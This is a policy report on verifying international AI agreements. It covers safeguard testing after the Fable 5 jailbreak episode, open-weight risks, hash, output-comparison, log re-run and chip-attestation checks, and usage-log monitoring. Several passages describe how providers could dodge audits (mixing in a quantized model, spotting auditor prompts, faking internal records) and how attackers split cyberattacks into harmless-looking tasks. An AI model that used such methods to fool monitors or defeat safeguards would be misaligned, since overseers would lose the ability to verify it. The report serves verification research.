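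Other AI models count as tools too. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, discusses how language models could help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models. GovAI believes data filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it. If so, better coding assistants would shorten the delay, and an old biological model could become more dangerous because an unrelated company released one of these assistants.

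The two states could add a clause on tools, but it would be hard to apply to software that customers write and run themselves. It would be easier to give the institute a right to retest the same checkpoint with the best tools available at the time. The retesting clause would also have to set out what happens after a bad result, since the company would have done nothing wrong.

### Safeguards that change or fail

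An operator that switches off a filter breaches clause 3. The capability result still holds because the weights are the same, but the safeguard result no longer applies because it was measured with the filter on. If attackers find a new way past filters that are still running, the danger may be just as great even though nobody has broken the agreement.

This can happen within days, as it did with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for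 foreign nationals because it had learned of a method Amazon researchers had used to get past the safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

Anthropic disputes that the discovery was serious. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The company then gave the attack task to eight less capable models, including two of OpenAI's, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government did not detail its concerns in its letter. But even by the company's account, thousands of hours of testing had missed a method that was discovered within days.

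Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

Clause 3, read literally, would have forbidden this repair until an institute had tested the new classifier. The drafters would need to let an operator install an urgent fix at once and have it tested afterwards. They would also need to address changes that could weaken safeguards. The new classifier blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, and Anthropic plans to refine it to block fewer. A company could make many small adjustments like this for honest commercial reasons and end up with weaker safeguards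 than the institute tested.

The Fable 5 case fits AISI's longer experience. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that finding them is becoming harder for some models and some kinds of request. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards differed by a factor of 40.

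A safeguard test is most useful as an estimate of how much effort an attack takes. That estimate can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an institute had previously reported that a set of filters would delay experts for several weeks, it would now need to check how long the filters withstand the automated attack.

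### A wider circle of users

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. One capability test can cover both products, but a safeguard test of Fable 5 reveals little about Mythos 5, whose safety depends much more on who is allowed to use it.

That choice can change after release. On 26 June, the US government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Clause 2 would allow each extension if the provider vetted the new users. It sets no maximum number of users, so a provider could expand access from fifty organisations to fifty thousand without breaching it.

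The risk grows with the number of users because each additional hostile user gets another chance to defeat the safeguards. Suppose one hostile attempt in 1,000 succeeds. With 100 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent. With 10,000 attempts, the provider should expect about ten successes a year. The institute's measurement of the safeguards is equally accurate in both cases, but a government that accepted the first risk might well have refused the second. A limit on the number of users, or a review when that number passed an agreed figure, would address this.

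Rules on users can also be hard to apply in practice. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to suspend everyone's access because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The example agreement would need a form of vetting that providers could carry out on the day it took effect.

### Copies and published weights

A copy of the weights outside the declared data centres breaches clause 1, whether a thief took it or the owner moved it. The capability test results still apply to the copy until someone alters the weights, but the safeguard test results no longer apply, because whoever holds the copy can run it without the safeguards.

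Publishing a model's weights has the same effect on a much larger scale. After the Amazon report, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users because they reached the model through systems that the company or its cloud partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. No single provider holds logs of how people use the model, and the copies may be on thousands of private machines in countries that never joined the agreement. Clauses 1 to 4 could then bind only the operators that inspectors found.

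Safety therefore depends mostly on the test before release, which has to cover what users may do to the model later. An institute would have to fine-tune the model, including on any material the developer had filtered out, and give it strong tools and a large token budget. Even then, it could not test the model with the tools of 2029. A cautious government would want the score to be well below the danger level, to leave room for future improvements.

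Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had similar cyber capabilities to leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap persists, a limit on one named closed model might delay wide access to a particular ability by only about half a year, unless the agreement also covered the publication of comparable models.

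Some checks remain possible after a model's weights are published. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. Inspectors could ask a large host which version it runs, which filters it applies and whom it serves, much as they would ask the original developer. The methods Baker and colleagues describe for large-scale computing might cover the largest hosts, but not a private user with one machine.

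Institutes can also download and test the altered versions that people publish. This would show whether someone had removed the refusals or restored a filtered ability, and it would not require the developer's cooperation. It would miss any version kept private, and a competent attacker would keep theirs private.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling the data as well. Their protein models needed data on a particular family of viruses to handle it well, and did not readily learn to do so from data on other families. Restricting the most dangerous data might therefore slow down anyone trying to undo the filtering. For protein models, however, most of the relevant data is already public.

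Supporters of open publication can reply that it lets anyone test a model without permission. Outside researchers can also repeat a test on exactly the same file years later, which would avoid the kind of confusion that arose over the two versions of Mythos Preview. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning exists because developers published their models' weights, as they did for the LLaMA-2 and Mistral models used in *Unforgotten Safety*. Independent testers may also find dangers that a government institute missed in its few weeks of access.

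This is a strong argument for publishing models that would be safe even after hostile fine-tuning. It is weaker for a model that might be dangerous, because testers would discover the danger too late to withdraw the model. They could still tell the people at risk, such as hospitals and power companies, what the model could do to their networks. That would give them a reason to repair the weaknesses, although attackers could read the same warning.

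## Is the model in use the model that was tested?

An institute that wants to rely in November on a test result from May needs evidence that the company's servers still run the tested checkpoint and filters. Customers face a similar problem, since a provider can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Most of the research addresses the customers' problem. A state that wanted to break an agreement would have more money than a company cutting costs and would probably try harder to avoid detection.

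### A hash of the weights and a signed list

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that matches an existing hash, or to recover a model's weights from their hash. A company could therefore give the hash to a rival state without revealing the model.

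The institute should compute the hash itself, from the file it loads for the test. If it accepts a hash from the company, it can't know that the hash belongs to the tested file. With its own hash, it can check whether a file found later, on an inspected server or a thief's computer, is the same as the tested one. But a matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the server uses that file to answer customers.

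Hashes also don't measure similarity. Providers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run. The quantized copy behaves much like the original but has an entirely different hash. The institute would have to test the version that the company serves, or agree in advance which other files count as the same model.

For clause 3 of the example agreement, which requires the tested safeguards, a hash of the weights isn't enough because the filters are separate software. The two states would need a signed deployment list that describes the whole service:

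- the hash of each permitted weights file;
- the hash of each filter, with the threshold at which it blocks a request;
- the system instructions, which are the hidden text that the provider places before each conversation;
- the tools the model may use;
- the software version and the settings for generating text.

The company and the institute would both sign and date the list. An urgent repair to a filter would require a new list, so the lists would show what should have been running on any day.

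Such a list is still only a proposal, but researchers have designed parts of it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, the provider publishes a hash of its reference model when it deploys the service. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), by the independent researcher Song, the provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. The first version leaves out separate classifiers, although a provider could commit to each of them in the same way. An agreement would have to include these classifiers because they can be part of a model's safeguards, as one was for GPT-5.5.

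### Comparing outputs from outside

The least intrusive check is to send the service some prompts and compare its answers with answers from the genuine model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, the test compares groups of answers. Let *s*(A, B) be the average number of positions at which an answer from group A and an answer from group B have the same token. The distance between the groups is then

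*D* = *s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − 2*s*(A, B).

If both groups come from the same model, answers match across the groups about as often as they match within them, and *D* is close to zero. A large *D* suggests different models. The tester can decide what counts as large by shuffling the answers between the groups many times and seeing how big *D* becomes by chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. The risk of accusing an honest provider was set at 5 per cent. More than half the time, the test also detected a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, even after a single pass through the data. The fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an inspector might be able to detect secret fine-tuning without knowing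 its subject.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The results don't show why, but quantization, a watermark or a faulty setting could each have caused this. Liang, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed, and the paper discloses this.

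Later work showed how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a full Llama model with answers from a quantized version. When the quantized version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. A provider could also avoid detection by recognising the auditor's prompts.

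A swap to an entirely different model is easier to detect, but still only if it happens often. *KBF* (2026) reports the share of requests a provider would have to divert before an audit caught it 95 per cent of the time. When requests to Opus went to Kimi-K2 instead, the share was 34 per cent with one round of questions and 23 per cent with two. When requests to Sonnet went to GLM-5, the shares were 75 and 55 per cent. Such an audit would be unlikely to catch a state that diverted 5 per cent of its traffic to an untested model.

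An auditor who compares a service with a single reference version may also mistake the provider's honest choices for a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own system prompts, software and temperature (a setting for how random the choice of words is), usually without documenting them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a swapped model in 78 per cent of cases and a small change of temperature in only 8 per cent. But it also flagged the same model in 61 per cent of cases when only the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works on an answer) had changed. A signed deployment list would help because the auditor could set up the reference in the same way as the service.

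Passing the test is weak evidence that the model in use is the right one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that the answers one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed from those of the official service. According to the study, a pass does not prove that a reseller serves the right model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

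An institute can use this method without having the weights. During the pre-deployment test, it could save several thousand answers to secret prompts, and later send each prompt to the public service once. This might reveal that a company had replaced the tested checkpoint for everyone, which could breach clause 4 or 5. It would not reveal a version that the company never offered to the public.

### Re-running logged requests

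Inspectors could check the operator's real traffic if the operator kept a record of each request, its answer and its random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices). They would pick some requests, rerun them with the tested weights on a machine they trust, and compare the answers with the recorded ones. An operator could not defeat this check by using the tested model only for suspected auditors.

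The inspectors need the weights, which a company would not hand to a rival state. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, so that neither can steal the model or tamper with the result. They say these clusters still have to be built.

The same request can also produce slightly different outputs on machines that are all running the tested model. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same short multiplication produces 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. The order can also change on a single machine, depending on how many other requests it is processing.

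When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model, given one prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts on commercial services and on their own copies of the models, also without random choice, and the outputs never matched exactly.

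One solution is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which every honest re-run produces identical bits, so any difference is evidence of a fault or fraud. This requires tight control of the hardware and software, and Badash and colleagues note that switching off the features that cause variation often slows the machines considerably. Their system, Hawkeye, instead reproduces a chip's rounding on an ordinary processor. It matched the matrix multiplications of three families of Nvidia chips in every test. The operator doesn't have to change anything, but the inspector must know which chip handled the request. Matrix multiplication is also only part of running a model, though the largest part.

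Karvonen and colleagues accept the variation and measure it. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. An inspector who has the weights and the random seed can recompute the scores and the noise, then measure how far the operator's token falls below the top result. The gap is zero if the inspector and operator get the same token. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest machines. A different model should produce more and larger gaps.

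The method was tested on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With 300 tokens of output, it separated heavily quantized models from unaltered ones almost perfectly. Milder quantization, which affected only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the main version of the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when honest providers used a mixture of chips. The experiment did not test fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how many tokens an inspector would need to detect a breach of clause 4.

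A more sensitive version compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect heavy quantization from two tokens. The operator has to save these records while serving customers. The operator could cheat by writing an answer with another model and feeding the text through the tested one to produce matching records. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

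In November 2025, researchers applied the token method to five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B. The results for two services fitted what the companies advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An inspector with a signed deployment list could have checked whether those companies were allowed to use the older prompt.

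Cryptographic proofs might one day make the trusted cluster unnecessary. Under Song's proposal, the provider would publish a proof with each answer, and anyone could check it without seeing the weights. The proof covers a random selection of the calculation's steps. Producing one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and leading models are far larger.

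Song's default settings would also let an operator replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require about 6.6 times as many sampled steps. Song argues that the higher limit is acceptable because the usual frauds, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make nearly the whole calculation wrong. The argument is weaker for safeguards, because an operator may be able to turn a refusal into a harmful answer by changing its first few words, and Song's proof does not guarantee that so small a change would be detected.

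### How many requests to re-run

Suppose the operator sends a fraction *f* of its requests to another model, and each re-run of such a request exposes the swap. As with a run of failed attempts in a capability test, the chance that *n* random requests all miss the swap is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To catch at least one with confidence *c*, the inspector sets this equal to 1 − *c*:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *c*, so *n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*).

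For *c* = 95 per cent, the formula gives 299 requests when *f* = 1 per cent and 2,995 when *f* = 0.1 per cent. The number hardly depends on the size of the service, so at *f* = 1 per cent, 299 re-runs would be enough for a million requests or a billion.

Random sampling is good at finding a regular practice but can easily miss a rare exception. If an operator diverts 100 of its ten million daily requests, which could be enough to help someone plan an attack, the inspector must re-run almost 300,000 of that day's requests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

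The assumption that re-running a swapped request always exposes the swap is also optimistic. If re-runs catch only half of the swaps, the inspector has to replace *f* with *f*/2, and the sample for *f* = 1 per cent grows from 299 to 598. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, 299 re-runs would produce about three alarms for an honest operator and about six for one that swapped 1 per cent of its requests. That difference could easily be due to chance. The inspector would need a more sensitive check for the flagged answers, or a much larger sample.

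Adding up evidence over many answers doesn't solve this. Karvonen and colleagues get their most reliable results from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and these show whether the batch as a whole is sound. If only one answer in a hundred comes from another model, the other 99 dilute the evidence. The formula therefore works best when each answer is long enough for the inspector to judge separately.

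The sample also has to be random. If the operator chooses the 299 requests, it can choose only ones that the tested model answered, which makes the calculation meaningless. To prevent this, the operator can first give the inspector a hash of every log entry. The inspector then picks entries at random, and the operator must produce the originals. If the operator has changed an entry since sending the hashes, the hash will not match. The agreement should count a missing entry as a failed check.

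A draw from the log can't include requests that the operator never logged. IMMACULATE describes a partial remedy in which an auditor poses as an ordinary customer. With each answer, the auditor receives a commitment, similar to a hash, to the scores the model used to choose its words. The auditor reveals who they are only after receiving the commitments, then demands proof that the calculation was correct. The operator can't deny having received the auditor's requests, but the method provides no evidence about other people's requests, so inspectors would need separate evidence that the log is complete.

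### Attestation by the chips

Some chips can report what they are running. They have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of the code. That code can then hash the weights it loads, and the chip signs the results with a secret key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the deployment list. The inspector also sends a new random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.

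*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the same code and weights in such an environment during the evaluation and again in deployment, which could show that the model in use is the one that was tested. Both sides would approve the code beforehand, and neither would see the other's secrets. AISI's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined used security features of this kind for the evaluation.

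The sealed environment appears to slow a model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the sealed environment. With 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed environment reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3 per cent. With a single request, output fell by 15 per cent. A leading model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, so the slowdown could be different.

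Attestation requires trust in the manufacturer instead of the operator. Song says the inspector must rely on the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through signals such as its power use. Attackers who extracted a chip's secret key could sign any statement. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, which under the example agreement would own the machines and could take its time dismantling them. The method Song discusses also doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

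China might also fear that Nvidia, an American company, had built a hidden weakness into its chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. Inspectors could scan a chip and compare its physical layout with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

A genuine signature can still mislead an inspector who doesn't understand the program. Approved code might load a different model an hour after it starts, or pass requests to another machine. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source software in the sealed environment and a reliable way to verify the hashes of the weights. An inspector would also need data-centre records to find out what the operator's other chips were doing.

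### What exists so far

| Part | State in late 2026 | What rival states would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Standard software | Access for the institute to the file it tests |
| Signed deployment list | On paper, with parts in prototypes | An agreed format that includes filters and tools |
| Comparison of outputs | Free software that researchers have used on commercial services | A way to detect small shares of diverted requests |
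| Re-running with allowance for rounding | Prototype with open code, tested on open-weight models | Trusted clusters, and trials on leading and fine-tuned models |
| Cryptographic proofs | Prototype for small models | Much faster proofs with stricter thresholds |
| Attestation | Commercial product in recent Nvidia chips | Chips that resist a state which owns them |

An institute could begin with the hash and a secret collection of saved answers at its next test, because neither needs new technology. Re-running may improve because companies want tools that catch faults in their own services early. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025 and caused the model to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English conversations. A company looking for its own mistakes will keep honest logs, but an inspector can't assume that a rival state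 will do the same.

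## What can usage logs show?

A usage log is a provider's record of its customers' accounts, their requests and the model's outputs. Inspectors would need it to re-run requests and find out which model answered them. They could also use it to see who received the answers, whether the filters were working and who fine-tuned the model. But providers often delete what their customers write within weeks, and under some contracts they keep none of it.

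### What providers keep, and for how long

OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and responses, from what it calls system data, which includes account information, profiles of individual users, billing information and usage statistics. Like any internet service, OpenAI can also see the network address a request comes from. The address suggests where the user is, though users can disguise their location by connecting through another country.

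OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs contain customers' content and the results from classifiers that look for harmful use. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default when customers use its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if necessary to prevent harm. Records of fine-tuning jobs remain until someone deletes them.

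Customers who object to this can apply for Zero Data Retention. If OpenAI approves, it keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, with a few exceptions such as images that may show child sexual abuse. Fine-tuning jobs are not eligible. OpenAI can also withdraw Zero Data Retention from a customer to investigate severe risks, but it promises written notice first, which would warn a customer who is misusing the model.

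Anthropic has a stricter rule for its most capable models: it keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, even if the customer uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their internal applications until Anthropic introduces a new system for storing the data. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this change, since the 30-day rule was still the default in late November.

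A thirty-day retention period is short for an agreement that would last for years. An inspector who came once a year would find about 8 per cent of that year's conversations. Anthropic may keep consumer chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them, but it removes users' identities, so these chats would be little help in checking who had access.

### Checking users, safeguards and fine-tuning

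Logs bear on three clauses of the example agreement.

| Clause | Records an inspector would use | Sign of a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, vetted users only | Account details and times of use | An account received answers but has no vetting file | The account holder may not be the person using it |
| 3, tested safeguards | Classifier results, with the version and threshold of each filter | Requests reached the model without passing through a filter | Without the content, nobody can repeat the filter's check |
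| 4, approved fine-tuning | Job records and training files | A job ran without approval, or a fine-tuned version has no job record | Someone can delete the records, and the provider's own training may not be in them |

Clause 2 is the least intrusive to check. The inspector compares the accounts that used the model with the accounts the provider vetted, and doesn't have to read any conversations. This would work even for customers with Zero Data Retention, because that arrangement covers content and not account data.

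Clause 3 requires more. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and tells the user. A log of which model answered each request would show how often the classifier blocked one. The classifier Anthropic introduced in July blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one, so the share of requests sent to Opus 4.8 should have risen. If that share later fell sharply, Anthropic might have refined the classifier, customers might have changed what they asked for, or someone might have switched the classifier off for some accounts. To find out, the inspector would have to run some of the logged requests through the tested classifier, which is possible only if the provider has kept the requests.

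For clause 4, the inspector would compare the fine-tuning jobs with the approvals. The agreement would have to forbid deleting job records and training files, since the inspector could not tell a deleted job from one that never took place.

### The access order of June 2026

The US government's order against Anthropic, received on 12 June 2026, is the closest real example of clause 2. The order suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

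Anthropic applied the suspension to everyone because it couldn't check nationality. The suspension covered the company's website, its API and partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

Even a passport check at login would not have identified every user. The National Law Review points out that people also reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools, autonomous agents or software that forwards requests automatically. If a foreign contractor types questions through an American company's account, the provider's log shows only the American company.

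A complete shutdown is fairly easy to check from outside. Anyone with an ordinary account could try Fable 5, and a single answer would have revealed a breach. Checking Mythos 5 became harder on 26 June, when the government let some American organisations use it again. After that, an answer from Mythos 5 was evidence of a breach only if the recipient had no permission, and an inspector would have needed the account records to establish that. Access by Anthropic's foreign employees would have appeared only in the company's internal records.

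CAISI tested the safeguards during these weeks, but neither Anthropic's published accounts nor the coverage by NDTV Profit and The Straits Times (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*) mentions any outside check on who had access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to detect security risks and inform the government of any malicious activity. The government therefore still depends on Anthropic to search its own logs and report what it finds.

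OpenAI also initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The example agreement avoids this objection by leaving the vetting to the provider, but the provider earns money from every customer it approves.

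Companies choose some access limits themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would let only a handful of partners use the most advanced cyber functions of its next model, Astra. OpenAI wanted to help companies prevent attacks without helping attackers. To check this limit, an inspector would need a log that records the level of access for each request, and would have to compare it with the list of approved partners. A list of Astra's customers would not be enough, because the limit applies only to certain functions of the model. OpenAI could add partners to the approved list at any time unless an agreement prevented it.

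### Deleted and missing entries

A provider that breaks a limit has a reason to alter its log. Inspectors can make later changes visible by requiring an append-only log, to which the operator may add entries but in which it may not change or remove any. The usual way to enforce this is a hash chain. Each entry *e* gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Suppose the operator sends the inspector the latest hash every evening. If the operator deletes entry 5,000 a month after logging it, the hash at that point and all later hashes change, so they no longer match the copies the inspector has received since the entry was logged. The protection depends on those outside copies, because an operator that kept all the hashes to itself could delete an entry and quickly recalculate the rest of the chain.

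The operator can delete old conversations without breaking the chain, because it keeps the hashes for years and the text for only 30 days. It should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who saw the hash of a short entry, such as an account name, could guess the entry by trying likely names. Once the text is deleted, the hash shows only that an entry existed, and nobody can work out what it contained.

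A hash chain can't reveal requests that the operator never recorded, because the recorded entries still form an unbroken chain. A random draw from the log can't reveal them either.

Customers' own records could expose some omissions from an operator's log. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for business customers for 30 days and advises those who need them longer to download them continuously. An inspector could ask randomly selected customers for their copies and look for the same entries in the operator's log, though a customer who took part in the violation would keep quiet. Unrecorded requests still use chips, so comparing the log with the data centre's computing capacity might reveal a large omission.

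### Who is behind the account?

A complete log can still give the wrong picture of who used the model, because the provider often doesn't deal with the user at all. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025) explained on behalf of Microsoft that its Azure cloud service kept prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days and that OpenAI had no access to them. An inspector who read only OpenAI's logs would have missed all of this use. Anthropic's retention rule also applies on its cloud partners' platforms, which helps. But a software company that builds a product on Claude may serve thousands of people through one account, and only that company knows who they are.

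Shared accounts cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If 40 people in a vetted laboratory use one login, the log can't show which of them asked about a pathogen, or whether one of them gave the password to a friend. Thieves also use vetted accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring how the account is used.

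Usage logs can help a developer uncover large-scale abuse that its checks on new accounts missed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for one honest customer, but Anthropic says it linked them through shared network addresses and other patterns in the requests.

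Governments and AI companies also use models. If an army runs a model on its own classified network, the requests don't pass through the provider's commercial service, so the provider's logs don't record them. The provider's researchers may also work with versions that no customer sees. The states would have to require separate logs for these uses, and they might well refuse to require them for military use.

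### What monitoring has found so far

The best evidence that log analysis works comes from companies' reports of misuse. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an operation it noticed in mid-September of that year. It attributed this to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the accounts as it identified them.

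The attackers had divided their work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A filter that examines each request separately would probably let both through.

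These reports include only the cases that the companies found and chose to publish. They don't show how many cases the companies missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

Researchers can see some changes without access to providers' logs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, examined 177,436 tools that let AI agents do things such as search the web, edit files or transfer money. The tools came from 19,388 public programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. An AI model sorted the tools into those for reading data, reasoning, and acting on the outside world. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 81 per cent of them.

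Download counts served as an estimate of use, but were available for only 3,854 of the programs. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools that take actions rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. Most of the tools that take actions were for tasks with moderate consequences, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. The method was part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities to monitor these transactions.

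This kind of monitoring can give early warning. An unofficial connection to Google Calendar appeared in the data in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. But a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool, which model they used it with or whether they had permission. Download data also leave out tools that run on remote servers and those that providers have already built into their chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. An institute could use the figures to decide which new tools to include when it retests a model, but not to prove a breach of the example agreement.

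### Rare violations among many conversations

Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100 million conversations are violations. A detector catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations. It raises

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms, and
- 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is genuine. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than 8,300 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. A detector that caught every violation would add only five true alarms and would not reduce the number of false ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be genuine.

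Grouping the alarms by account can help a lot. Suppose the conversations come from a million accounts, with 100 from each. An honest account would raise 0.1 false alarms on average, and the chance of it raising five or more is about 7 in 100 million if the alarms are independent. A reviewer who looked only at accounts with at least five alarms would probably see no honest ones. If ten accounts had committed ten violations each, the reviewer would almost certainly find all ten.

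In practice the alarms would not be independent. A security consultant might trigger several every day through legitimate work and end up at the top of the reviewer's list. And if the violations came from 100 accounts with one violation each, hardly any would reach five alarms. The provider would have to link the accounts, for instance through a shared payment card or network address. Anthropic justifies keeping data for 30 days on the grounds that a system that discards each conversation immediately can't connect it with later ones or with other accounts.

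The base-rate problem mostly doesn't apply to clause 2 when the breach is an account without a vetting file, because comparing the list of accounts with the list of vetting files produces few false alarms. It does apply when the inspector has to find impostors among the vetted accounts.

### Privacy and what inspectors could learn

People and companies put medical details, legal advice and trade secrets into their prompts. According to CX Today, Anthropic's 30-day rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of its new models, and regulated banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business. Customers who don't trust an American provider with their data for a month are unlikely to accept inspectors from a rival state. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint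 could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever collects it.

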